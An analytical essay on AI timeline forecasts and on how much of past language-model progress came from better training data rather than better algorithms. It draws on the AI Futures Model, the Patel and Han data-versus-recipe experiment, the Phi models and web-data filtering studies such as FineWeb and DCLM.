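The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, relies less on comparisons with the human brain and more on benchmarks. Its main evidence is a trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. The trend was measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The forecasters extend it to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach an "Automated Coder", which could replace an AI project's entire coding staff. They then model how AI would speed up its own development, first by writing code and later by choosing which experiments to run.

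The forecasters describe data, along with compute and labour, as an input whose growth could slow. Their model has separate quantities for compute and labour but none for data, because it implicitly ties data to algorithms.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the model's results by hand. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and data bottlenecks it leaves out, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift is due to data, but Lifland's description suggests a small part. Lifland guessed that modelling data explicitly would lengthen the forecast "a bit", at least if developers could not rely fully on synthetic data.

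Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, was generally unconvinced by claims about the limits of current methods, except on data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each example. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human efficiency. Kokotajlo also thought AI could plausibly automate AI research without matching human efficiency, if developers trained it in many more environments and on much longer tasks.

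The project's timelines have since become much shorter. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the AI Futures Project (November 2026) put the likely arrival of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. That estimate does not show whether the supply of good data is growing at the same pace. If the project still ties data to algorithms, its forecast assumes that faster research also improves data faster, and it depends on that assumption more than it did in 2025.

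### Where critics expect data to run short

In a post on the forum LessWrong reviewing Davidson's report, Trent Kannegieter disputed the idea that AI already has a "data overhang", a surplus of useful data that current models cannot yet exploit. Kannegieter argued that a lack of good data holds back progress in robotics and specialised knowledge. The robotics example does little to weaken Davidson's forecast, which covers only cognitive work. Specialised knowledge is a more serious problem, because cognitive work includes law, engineering and medicine, and much of what practitioners know is never published on the web.

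Kannegieter considered the point secondary, however, and disagreed more with Davidson's assumption that the algorithms of 2020 could produce human-level AI given enough compute. Kannegieter expected human-level AI to take another major breakthrough or two, after which models would need less data as well as less compute. On that view, a shortage of data results partly from inefficient algorithms.

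Critics on internet forums have similarly argued that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, overlooks long-form data, such as complete records of work that took weeks or months. A developer can collect thousands of short programming exercises and check the answers automatically, but a six-month software project produces one outcome, and most of the decisions that led to it go unrecorded.

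Cotra's formula does require more compute for longer tasks. Lengthening the horizon H from ten seconds to one month raises the compute requirement by a factor of roughly 260,000. By default, the AI Futures Model instead treats each doubling of task length as easier than the last. Its designers reason that the trend in task length must shoot upward if AI is eventually to beat people at tasks of every length. Users can choose a trend in which doublings get harder, which would make sense for someone who takes the long-form objection seriously. But the trend line would not show whether a slowdown came from a shortage of long records or from something else.

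In an online exchange about Davidson's model, a critic argued that as AI takes over more of the research, the supply of thinking will grow much faster than the supply of training data, so data will increasingly hold progress back. The critic added that the shortage of data might be most limiting at about human level, where models surpass what people have written.

A defender of the model agreed that it ignores possible data bottlenecks, but doubted they would matter much by then. Mathematicians create new material to learn from by publishing proofs and building on one another's work, and a large population of capable AI systems could do the same. Mathematics is a favourable example because checking a proof doesn't require running an experiment or waiting for a product to succeed. The analogy is weaker for medicine or management, where it can take years to find out whether an idea was right.

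### Why forecasters left data out

Defenders of biological anchors say critics misread the framework, which they argue treats compute as the scarcest input, not the only one. Developers can usually get more data by spending money, and a company that can afford a billion dollars of compute for one training run can probably afford to collect the data for it too. If chips became plentiful and data scarce, companies would shift their efforts to data.

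This is a reasonable argument for leaving data out of a simple model. It is strongest for material that people can produce in parallel, such as worked answers to exam questions. Money does less to shorten delays. A company can pay a thousand teams to record their work, but a record of a six-month project still takes six months to make.

Another defence is that the past trend in software progress already includes gains from better data. That is true if researchers measured the trend by comparing whole language models from different years, each with its own training text, but the defence is weaker for some forecasts. Much of Davidson's evidence on software came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where researchers measured how much less compute later programs needed to match a 2012 result. OpenAI put the doubling time for this efficiency at 16 months. Those programs all learned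 from the same photographs, so better data could contribute little to the trend. Davidson then followed Cotra in assuming a slower doubling time of 2.5 years for the training of human-level AI. That cautious rate might happen to leave room for data gains, but nobody had measured those gains and included them.

Both forecasts have so far been too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a later check found Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. With newer figures for compute and software, the median in Davidson's model moves from 2043 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. No data shortage severe enough to make these forecasts too fast has appeared yet. But the record so far is a weak test of what will happen when training runs need far more text than they do now.

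### What each choice risks

Cotra, Davidson and GATE leave out the supply of data, so a sudden abundance or shortage of good data could make their forecasts wrong without changing any number in the models.

The AI Futures Model includes data in its trend for algorithms. This works while both improve at their usual pace, but the assumption matters much more if AI starts to accelerate research. Suppose, for illustration, that software progress reduces the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that better algorithms and better data contribute equally. Each contributes a factor of √3, or about 1.7, per year.

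Suppose AI makes algorithmic research five times faster. If data also improves five times faster, a year brings five years' worth of progress in both, and the total gain is 3⁵, or 243-fold. If data keeps improving at its old rate, the gain is (√3)⁵ × √3, or 27-fold. Both forecasts match the progress before the acceleration equally well, so we can't use past trends to choose between them.

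## How much past progress came from better data?

Tying data to algorithms can make a forecast wrong only to the extent that data matters, so it helps to know how much of the past progress in software came from each. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of it had come from data for about three years. Millidge wanted forecasters to split "algorithmic progress", the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain, into algorithms and data.

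Millidge's main example compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Their architecture and training setup are almost the same, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers trained it on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it close to what benchmarks test. Millidge likened this to tutoring a child from birth for one exam. He argued that even with an endless supply of text like Llama 2's, a developer would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3.

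The comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's datasets were also bigger, as Millidge acknowledged. Millidge also counted reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers as a real algorithmic advance, though one that depended heavily on having good tasks. Millidge offered the argument as an impression from working in the field and proposed testing it by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on each year's data, with compute held fixed.

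### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a small version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one open model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training settings). The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which web pages would most improve a model.

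Patel and Han trained every recipe on every dataset, 49 combinations, at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They measured compute multipliers at budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks. All runs used the same tokenizer and context length. For each combination they searched for the best split between parameters and tokens, and they repeated the runs behind the main curves at least three times.

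At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data multiplied efficiency by 12.0, and six years of better recipes multiplied it by 3.7. Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more efficiency from data than from recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because multipliers compound, comparing their logarithms makes more sense. The natural logarithms are 2.48 for data and 1.31 for recipes, so data accounts for 66% of the total and recipes for 34%.

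These were tiny models. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the best use of 10¹⁹ FLOP is to train a model with about 270 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. The Swiss model Apertus used over 600,000 times as much compute.

The experiment was also so small that it could capture little, if any, of the benefit of newer datasets being larger. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens and the model needs only 6 billion, so the extra text in later, far larger datasets is of no use at this budget. The 12.0x therefore reflects better text almost entirely. A developer training a model like Apertus on 15 trillion tokens would have run out of OpenWebText almost immediately.

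### Why the two gains do not multiply

If the gains from data and recipes were fully separate, using both would give 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44x. Patel and Han also measured the joint gain directly, by comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data. They found a gain of 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over six years.

Random error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The margin of one standard deviation around the joint figure runs from about 11x to 20x, and multiplying the low ends of the margins for data and recipes still gives 26x. However, Patel and Han warn that the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their margins, because they could tune only some of the settings.

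The gains from the new data and the new recipe seem to overlap, so the credit each one gets depends on which comes first. If both separate multipliers start from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data, changing the data first gives a 12.0x gain, and the new recipe then adds only 1.25x. Changing the recipe first gives a 3.7x gain, and the new data then adds about 4x.

The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, divides an overlapping gain by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Averaging the logarithms here gives about 7.0x for data and 2.1x for recipes, which multiply to 15x. Data's share rises slightly, to 72%. Millidge's side of the argument therefore still holds after the correction, but a forecaster who multiplied the two published figures would overstate the total gain threefold.

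Patel and Han nevertheless call the gains mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset accounts for 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. A better dataset therefore raises the score by a similar number of points whichever recipe a developer uses. This supports the claim that data has its own effect at fixed compute, but it doesn't show that the compute multipliers can be multiplied.

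Adding points would be equivalent to multiplying compute only if every tenfold increase in compute raised every combination's score by the same number of points. If the best combination's score rises more steeply, each point of its lead corresponds to less compute saved, and the joint multiplier is lower. The 88% also describes the whole grid, at a single budget and with one run per combination, so it could hide a large departure from the pattern in the combination that matters here, the newest recipe on the newest data.

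A similar shortfall appears when researchers combine several algorithmic improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much newer components improve a small transformer and compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7x over the LSTM, but the modern transformer achieved 7.9x.

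They suggest an analogy with cars. If a mechanic puts a Model T engine into a modern car, the car may run worse than the original Model T did, because its other parts don't suit the engine. Anyone who judged the modern engine by that swap would overrate it. Testing components one at a time can exaggerate their value in the same way.

### Studies that left data in the remainder

Before Patel and Han's experiment, estimates of software progress mostly came from comparing published models from different years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for text, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) did it for images. The table compares them with the two experimental studies. Only Patel and Han changed the training text and measured the result.

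| Study | Test of performance | Estimated gain from better methods | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks | 15x from 2019 to 2025 | Varied the dataset; omitted expert-written data and new methods for making synthetic data |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction of fixed texts, such as Wikipedia articles | Required compute halves every 8 months | Counted tokens; left quality in the remainder |
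| Erdil and Besiroglu | Classification of photographs | Required compute halves every 9 months | Counted images; left quality in the remainder |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction of web text | 3,360x from 2012 to 2023 | Used one dataset throughout; left an outside estimate for data out of the total |

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which both penalties shrink over time:

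L = (A/N^α) × e^(−p(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−q(Y−Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a reference year. The rate p describes how quickly developers learned to get more from each parameter, and q how quickly they learned to get more from each token. Filtering out low-quality text would raise q, but so would an algorithm that learned more from the same unfiltered text. Ho and colleagues list the formula's inability to separate these two causes among its limitations.

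A study led by Anson Ho offers limited support for Millidge's view. It used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement from a 2012 language model to GPT-3. Larger models accounted for 48.6%, more text for 32.4%, better use of each token for 16.8%, and better use of each parameter for 2.1%. Almost nine-tenths of the gain in efficiency therefore came from better use of data. Ho later described this as weak evidence in an Epoch AI essay, because the margins of error were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

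Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a related formula to models tested on ImageNet. Between AlexNet, a 2012 model, and the much later ViT-e, they credited 41.6% of the improvement to algorithms, 43.6% to compute and 14.8% to training on more images. When they started from a stronger model, ResNeXt-101, the share credited to more images rose to 28.1%.

In contrast to the result for text, Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute-saving algorithms explained four to eleven times as much of the improvement in vision models as data-saving ones. Their formula divides progress differently from Ho and colleagues', with a term for compute instead of parameters. Because many ImageNet models learned from the same photographs, the vision result is also poor evidence about how much improvements in text data have contributed.

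Comparing published models is difficult because developers usually change the recipe and the data together. In an online debate about these estimates, one participant pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The participant saw no single published technique that could explain the gap and attributed it to algorithmic skill. Another replied that Gopher's training set contained about twenty times as much text from books, which could also explain the scores.

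The estimate also depends on the test used. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed set of texts. Better data might improve a model's answers in mathematics or programming without much improving its predictions of Wikipedia text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. Its main estimate of software progress was 6x a year, twice the 3x a year estimated from text prediction. We would expect this difference if data helps most with the tasks developers care about. However, the later estimate also includes some gains from post-training, and the two estimates' margins of error overlap almost entirely.

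### Algorithmic gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues kept data constant by training on a single web dataset, C4. Most of the newer components they tested improved efficiency by less than 2x, and the combined effect was far too small to explain the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for roughly a decade. They looked for the rest in algorithmic changes that help more as compute grows, and found that the switch from LSTMs to transformers was one.

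In the fitted curves, the loss beyond what a perfect predictor would have falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times larger with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, this ratio grew from 7.9x at one level of loss to 29x at a lower one.

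Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gives a total gain of 3,360x. On a log scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla team's correction of Kaplan's advice on model size. Both changes produce far larger gains in large training runs than in small ones.

The projection is fragile because it extends to about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485x to 35,860x. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, gave the total as 6,930x. The main finding, that transformers gain on LSTMs as compute grows, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

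About 6.5x of the original 22,000x remains unexplained. This gap reflects errors in the projection and improvements the team didn't test, as well as any contribution from data. Some readers took it as the most that data could have contributed, but one of the paper's authors rejected that reading in an online discussion, saying the team had claimed neither that data must fill the gap nor that the gap explains capabilities more broadly. Both studies measure how well models predict text, so the gap puts no limit on how much data has improved performance at other tasks.

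Software progress is harder to define when an algorithm's benefits grow with compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines that developers adopt transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, a researcher who uses LSTMs as the baseline will record tenfold algorithmic progress after 2018, even though no one has improved an algorithm.

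Whether Ho and colleagues' method makes this mistake is disputed. In principle, it compares models from different years at the same compute, so it should find no progress in Byrnes's example. But later models nearly always used more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses projections from Gundlach and colleagues to compare the gains from better algorithms between 2017 and 2025 with and without growth in compute. The estimated gain is 21,400x with the historical growth in compute, but only 155x with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and most of that 155x comes from the original switch to transformers. If a forecaster credits the difference to compute, there is much less software progress left to explain, and data may account for a larger share of it.

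Patel and Han's experiment doesn't measure either of the two large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a transformer. Patel and Han also chose the best model size for every combination, so Kaplan's advice on model size didn't affect the results for the 2019 recipe. Their 3.7x figure therefore covers only the smaller changes since 2019, and some of those may have had little effect at the scale they tested.

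They also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of model research, since its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. They compare the result to a container ship, which may be no faster than a sailing boat but can carry thousands of tons of cargo. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and researchers developed ways around each problem.

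A multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not capture model research that helps developers use more compute, because a 2019 recipe can already use that much. Without this research, developers might have been unable to use 10²⁵ FLOP productively, however good their text was. Model research could therefore have contributed more to overall progress, even with the finding that data supplied two-thirds of the efficiency gain.

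### Does better data still help larger models?

Patel and Han suspect that the benefit from better data shrinks as models grow. A small model can store only a limited amount, so its developer has to choose the training text carefully, while a large model can absorb more mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer of a large model may have to repeat it many times.

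Some evidence for this comes from outside language models. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes models trained on captioned images. At the smallest training budget, keeping only the 10–20% of examples that a quality filter ranked highest worked best. With 20 times as much training, the order reversed, and the most lenient filter, which kept 40%, worked best. The strictest filter had left so few examples that the model saw each one too often. For language models, Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

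Larger experiments on text show that the choice of dataset still matters at scales well beyond Patel and Han's. Gundlach and colleagues looked at a comparison of web datasets at budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The makers of DCLM, one of the datasets, claimed a 10x gain in efficiency for it, but most of the older datasets were within 3x of one another. These figures are lower than 12.0x, which would fit a shrinking benefit, but they don't establish one because the datasets and tests were different.

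*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) gives results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Training each model took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. According to Nvidia, a model trained on its Nemotron-CC dataset scored on average 3 points higher than one trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset. Allen-Zhu's architectural improvement, which adds direct connections between neighbouring tokens, raised the average score by 0.8 points at the same scale.

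The comparison favours data, but it is rough. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, and a single architectural change isn't equivalent to a whole new dataset. Nemotron-CC also includes web text that a language model has rewritten, so some of its advantage comes from synthetic data.

Allen-Zhu's results also suggest that small experiments understate the benefit of better architectures. In carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, most differences between architectures disappeared. They became measurable only with ten or twenty times as many tokens. Patel and Han's largest runs used about a seventy-fifth of the compute of the 100-billion-token runs. At 8 billion parameters, the new connections let a model reach the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens, so one small change gave a multiplier of roughly 1.4x.

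Easy benchmarks can miss architectural differences at any scale. Allen-Zhu trained several "linear" models, which use less compute than a transformer to carry information through a text. Some matched or beat transformers on standard tests but could not reliably retrieve a fact from a passage of 500 tokens. Tests like OLMES consist mostly of short questions that draw on general knowledge, so they may capture the gains from better training text but miss some of the gains from better architecture.

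### How much of total progress the experiment explains

Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, much slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 3x a year. Over six years, 3x a year compounds to 729x, nearly 50 times the 15x in the experiment. Data's share of that 15x may therefore differ from its share of total progress.

Patel and Han list several possible reasons for the difference. They tested small models on one kind of benchmark, used the same tokeniser throughout and gave every recipe the same short context. They mostly used selections from Common Crawl and left out new sources, text written by experts, and newer methods for making synthetic data. The experiment covered no post-training, although they say many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

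Byrnes reached a more even split from one case. Nanochat, a small open training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost around $43,000, about 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the 600x could be the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, data would account for 45% of the improvement on a log scale. Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the known total and claims no experience of training language models.

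Ho's reassessment in the 2026 Epoch AI essay also gives data a large role. Ho's best guess is that software progress, including post-training, is now about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in architecture and training algorithms could explain so much, and thinks most of the gain came from better data, with a significant contribution from algorithms that work better at scale.

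One of Ho's reasons for crediting better data is that capabilities improved over the previous year although training compute grew little. Better data can explain this more easily than an algorithm that needs more compute to show its advantage. However, some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude models that had learned from synthetic data or from stronger models. Ho concludes that neither better data nor better algorithms clearly explain the measured progress.

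A rough calculation shows how uncertain data's share is. Suppose that software improved 3x a year from 2019 to 2025, or 729x in total, and that the gains Patel and Han measured carry over to large models. If the overlap is divided evenly, the measured gains from data account for 7.0x of that total, which is 29% on a log scale. Data's full share is then 29% if everything the experiment missed was algorithmic, and 88% if everything it missed was data, such as expert-written examples and synthetic text.

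## Can carefully chosen data make a small model match a larger one?

Microsoft Research has gone further than most developers in testing how much a small model can gain from better text. Since 2023 it has released the Phi series of small language models, and its researchers put most of their effort into choosing or writing the training data. Several Phi models matched models many times their size on well-known benchmarks, and people who think forecasters overrate compute often cite these results.

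### The Phi models

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python programs. They thought ordinary code from the web was poor training material because many files make no sense without other files, consist of routine settings, or bury the interesting logic in badly documented functions. They wanted text more like a good textbook.

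The researchers filtered 35 billion tokens of public code and programming questions down to about 6 billion. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A model asked repeatedly for a lesson tends to produce nearly the same one each time, so they varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook and the name of the function in each exercise.

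Phi-1 was trained on about eight passes through this material, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test in which a model writes Python functions from short descriptions. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, used about 230 times as much training compute and solved 33.6%. Part of phi-1's advantage came from its focus on Python, since StarCoder was trained on dozens of programming languages. Phi-1 also beat PaLM-Coder, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which solved 35.9%. GPT-4 did much better than all three, at 67%.

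The next model, phi-1.5, extended the approach to common-sense reasoning. It was the same size as phi-1, and *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports results comparable to those of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A version trained only on filtered web pages scored under 3% on school mathematics problems. Phi-1.5, which used synthetic textbooks and no web pages, reached 40.2% when it could answer by writing code. Such a large gain seems to reflect the data's coverage more than its quality, since the version trained on web pages had learned almost nothing about solving these problems.

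By 2024 the team was training on trillions of tokens. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes phi-3-mini, which learned general knowledge from filtered web pages and then trained on a stricter selection mixed with synthetic text. The developers deliberately removed some accurate pages. They thought the result of a particular Premier League match might be useful to a very large model, but that a small model's limited capacity was better used for reasoning.

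Phi-4 followed in December 2024. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), 40% of Phi-4's training tokens were synthetic text and another 15% came from web pages that a model had rewritten. Each synthetic document started from a "seed", such as a passage from a book or a question from a forum. To choose questions, the team had a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if the answers were completely inconsistent, because it was too hard or unclear. Minor errors in a seed could badly damage the documents made from it, so the team also worked hard to clean the human text.

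The table gives one prominent result for each of the three models. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule and cover only the final pretraining run.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 (2023) | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 50.6% on HumanEval | StarCoder, 15.5 billion parameters: 33.6% |
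| phi-3-mini (2024) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 68.8% on MMLU | Mixtral 8x7B, 45 billion parameters: 70.5% |
| phi-4 (2024) | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 80.4% on MATH | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters: 66.3% |

MATH consists of competition mathematics problems. Meta reports a higher score for Llama 3.3 (77%) than Abdin and colleagues, who suggest that their strict rules about answer format may have lowered the score they measured.

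Microsoft increased training compute about 2,100-fold in the 18 months between phi-1 and phi-4. Better text let each model compete with larger ones, but the developers still wanted far more compute for the next model. This suggests that good data could not replace compute, since otherwise they could have kept using the same amount of compute as phi-1.

### What the small models lacked

Phi models were much weaker at recalling facts. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, phi-3-mini scored 64.0% and Mixtral 82.2%. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0, compared with 20.9 for Llama 3.3 and 39.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The developers had also trained phi-4 to avoid making up answers, which may have lowered its score further.

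The Phi-3 team blamed the model's size, because a network with 3.8 billion parameters can't store many facts. Training data also affects how much a model knows. While developing phi-4, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text. It scored 12.1 points higher than the similar-sized phi-3-medium on HumanEval but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. The synthetic text demonstrated reasoning well but left out much of what people have written about the world. A developer who wants both strong reasoning and broad knowledge must therefore keep a lot of ordinary web text and use a larger model to store what it contains.

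Phi-4 and phi-3-medium are useful to compare because they have the same number of parameters and almost the same architecture, though phi-4 processed about twice as many tokens. The finished version of phi-4 scored 80.4% on MATH, compared with 44.6% for phi-3-medium, a gap of nearly 36 points. After pretraining alone, phi-4 led by only 8.9 points on a somewhat different version of the test. Most of the improvement in score therefore seems to have come from post-training, which also relied heavily on synthetic data but introduced new training techniques too.

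Results from Microsoft's Phi-3 models give some support to Patel and Han's suspicion that better data helps larger models less. Microsoft trained the larger Phi-3 models on nearly the same data as the smallest, and some benchmark scores rose much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion. The developers suspected that the data mixture no longer suited the 14-billion-parameter model.

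Later developers have kept most of the recipe. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a pretraining collection of 5 trillion tokens, with a better filter, phi-4's synthetic text and a higher proportion of reasoning examples. *Beyond Rephrasing* (July 2026) returned to the textbook idea and found that organising synthetic material at the level of a whole book improves it for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The approach has also spread well beyond small models, as shown by Alibaba's Qwen3, which Millidge used as his main example of progress from data.

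### Experiments that change only the text

The Phi comparisons mix the effects of data with differences in training and testing. Two public projects from 2024 varied only the training text.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built a 15-trillion-token dataset called FineWeb from Common Crawl. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested each step in building it by training 1.71-billion-parameter models that were identical apart from their data. They trained two models on each version of the data, using different random samples, to reduce the effect of chance. They trained more than 70 models in total.

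The team expected that removing duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots of the web would help, but it made almost no difference to the scores. In one old snapshot, this removed 90% of the text, and the remaining 10% was worse than what had been removed and more likely to contain adverts and meaningless lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked much better.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of experiment into a competition. The organisers supplied 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and entrants chose which text to keep. Everyone trained models with the same code and settings, and each dataset was judged by how well the resulting model did on 53 tests. The organisers' own entry, a 3.8-trillion-token dataset usually called DCLM, kept about 1.6% of the original text.

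Li and colleagues used DCLM to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much compute. Another model of the same size, trained on only 280 billion tokens, beat Llama 2 7B by 5 percentage points with a seventh of the compute. Both savings come from comparisons with Meta's models, whose recipes differed, so they don't measure the effect of data alone. They are still in the same range as the 12.0x that Patel and Han found for six years of better datasets.

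Testing datasets is practical only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several model sizes. Scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 400 million and 0.98 with scores at 3 billion. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets. When they ranked the datasets using models with 150 million parameters, they correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time.

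Choosing correctly four times in five is accurate enough to save a lot of money, but the errors would matter in a large training run. The range of compute tested is also much smaller than the gap between these experiments and a leading commercial model.

### How a quality classifier works

Li and colleagues found that the most important step was filtering with a classifier, a small model that scores each page. FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, is a well-documented example. Its makers proceeded roughly as follows:

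1. They extracted the main text from each web page, then used simple rules to remove adult sites, pages that weren't in English, repetitive text and duplicates. This left the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb.
2. They asked a large language model, Llama 3 70B, to rate about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
3. They trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings.
4. The smaller model scored every page in FineWeb, which would have been far too expensive with the large one.
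5. They kept the pages that scored at least 3.

*GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a minimum score of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, and a minimum of 2 left 5.4 trillion. Models trained on the more strictly filtered set did much better on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science. Penedo and colleagues reported that models trained on FineWeb-Edu needed almost ten times fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score as models trained on a competing public dataset. For models of the same size, that means almost ten times less training compute.

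Phi-1's filter worked similarly. GPT-4 rated around 100,000 code samples for their value to a beginner, and a simple classifier learned to copy its judgements. Gunasekar and colleagues then trained two 350-million-parameter models. The one trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.19% on HumanEval, even after about 200 billion tokens. The one trained on filtered code reached 17.68% in three-eighths as many training steps. The compute multiplier was at least 2.7 and could have been much higher, because more training on the unfiltered code had stopped helping.

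A classifier selects text that resembles what its makers count as good. Li and colleagues got their best results from a very simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its examples of good text were mainly answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. A 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter. Human judgements of which pages were good were of little use.

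Which data counts as good also depends on the benchmark. Pages with high educational value resemble the exam questions in MMLU, so they should raise MMLU scores more than they improve other abilities. When Penedo and colleagues raised FineWeb-Edu's minimum educational score above 3, results improved on knowledge and reasoning tests but got worse on two tests of everyday common sense. A filter that saves a lot of compute on one task may therefore waste it on another.

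### When strict filtering stops helping

With a large enough compute budget, a developer must either repeat strictly filtered text or include worse pages. The corrected Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of when this happens. The table shows the largest compute-optimal training run that each version of FineWeb could supply without repetition.

| Version | Tokens | Largest run without repetition (FLOP) |
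|---|---|---|
| Minimum educational score of 3 | 1.3 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Minimum educational score of 2 | 5.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| No educational filter | 15 trillion | 8 × 10²⁵ |

Developers who train small models for longer than the optimum would run out of data sooner. To match Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens, they would need to make almost 12 passes over the strictest version. GneissWeb addresses this problem with a milder filter that kept around 10 trillion tokens.

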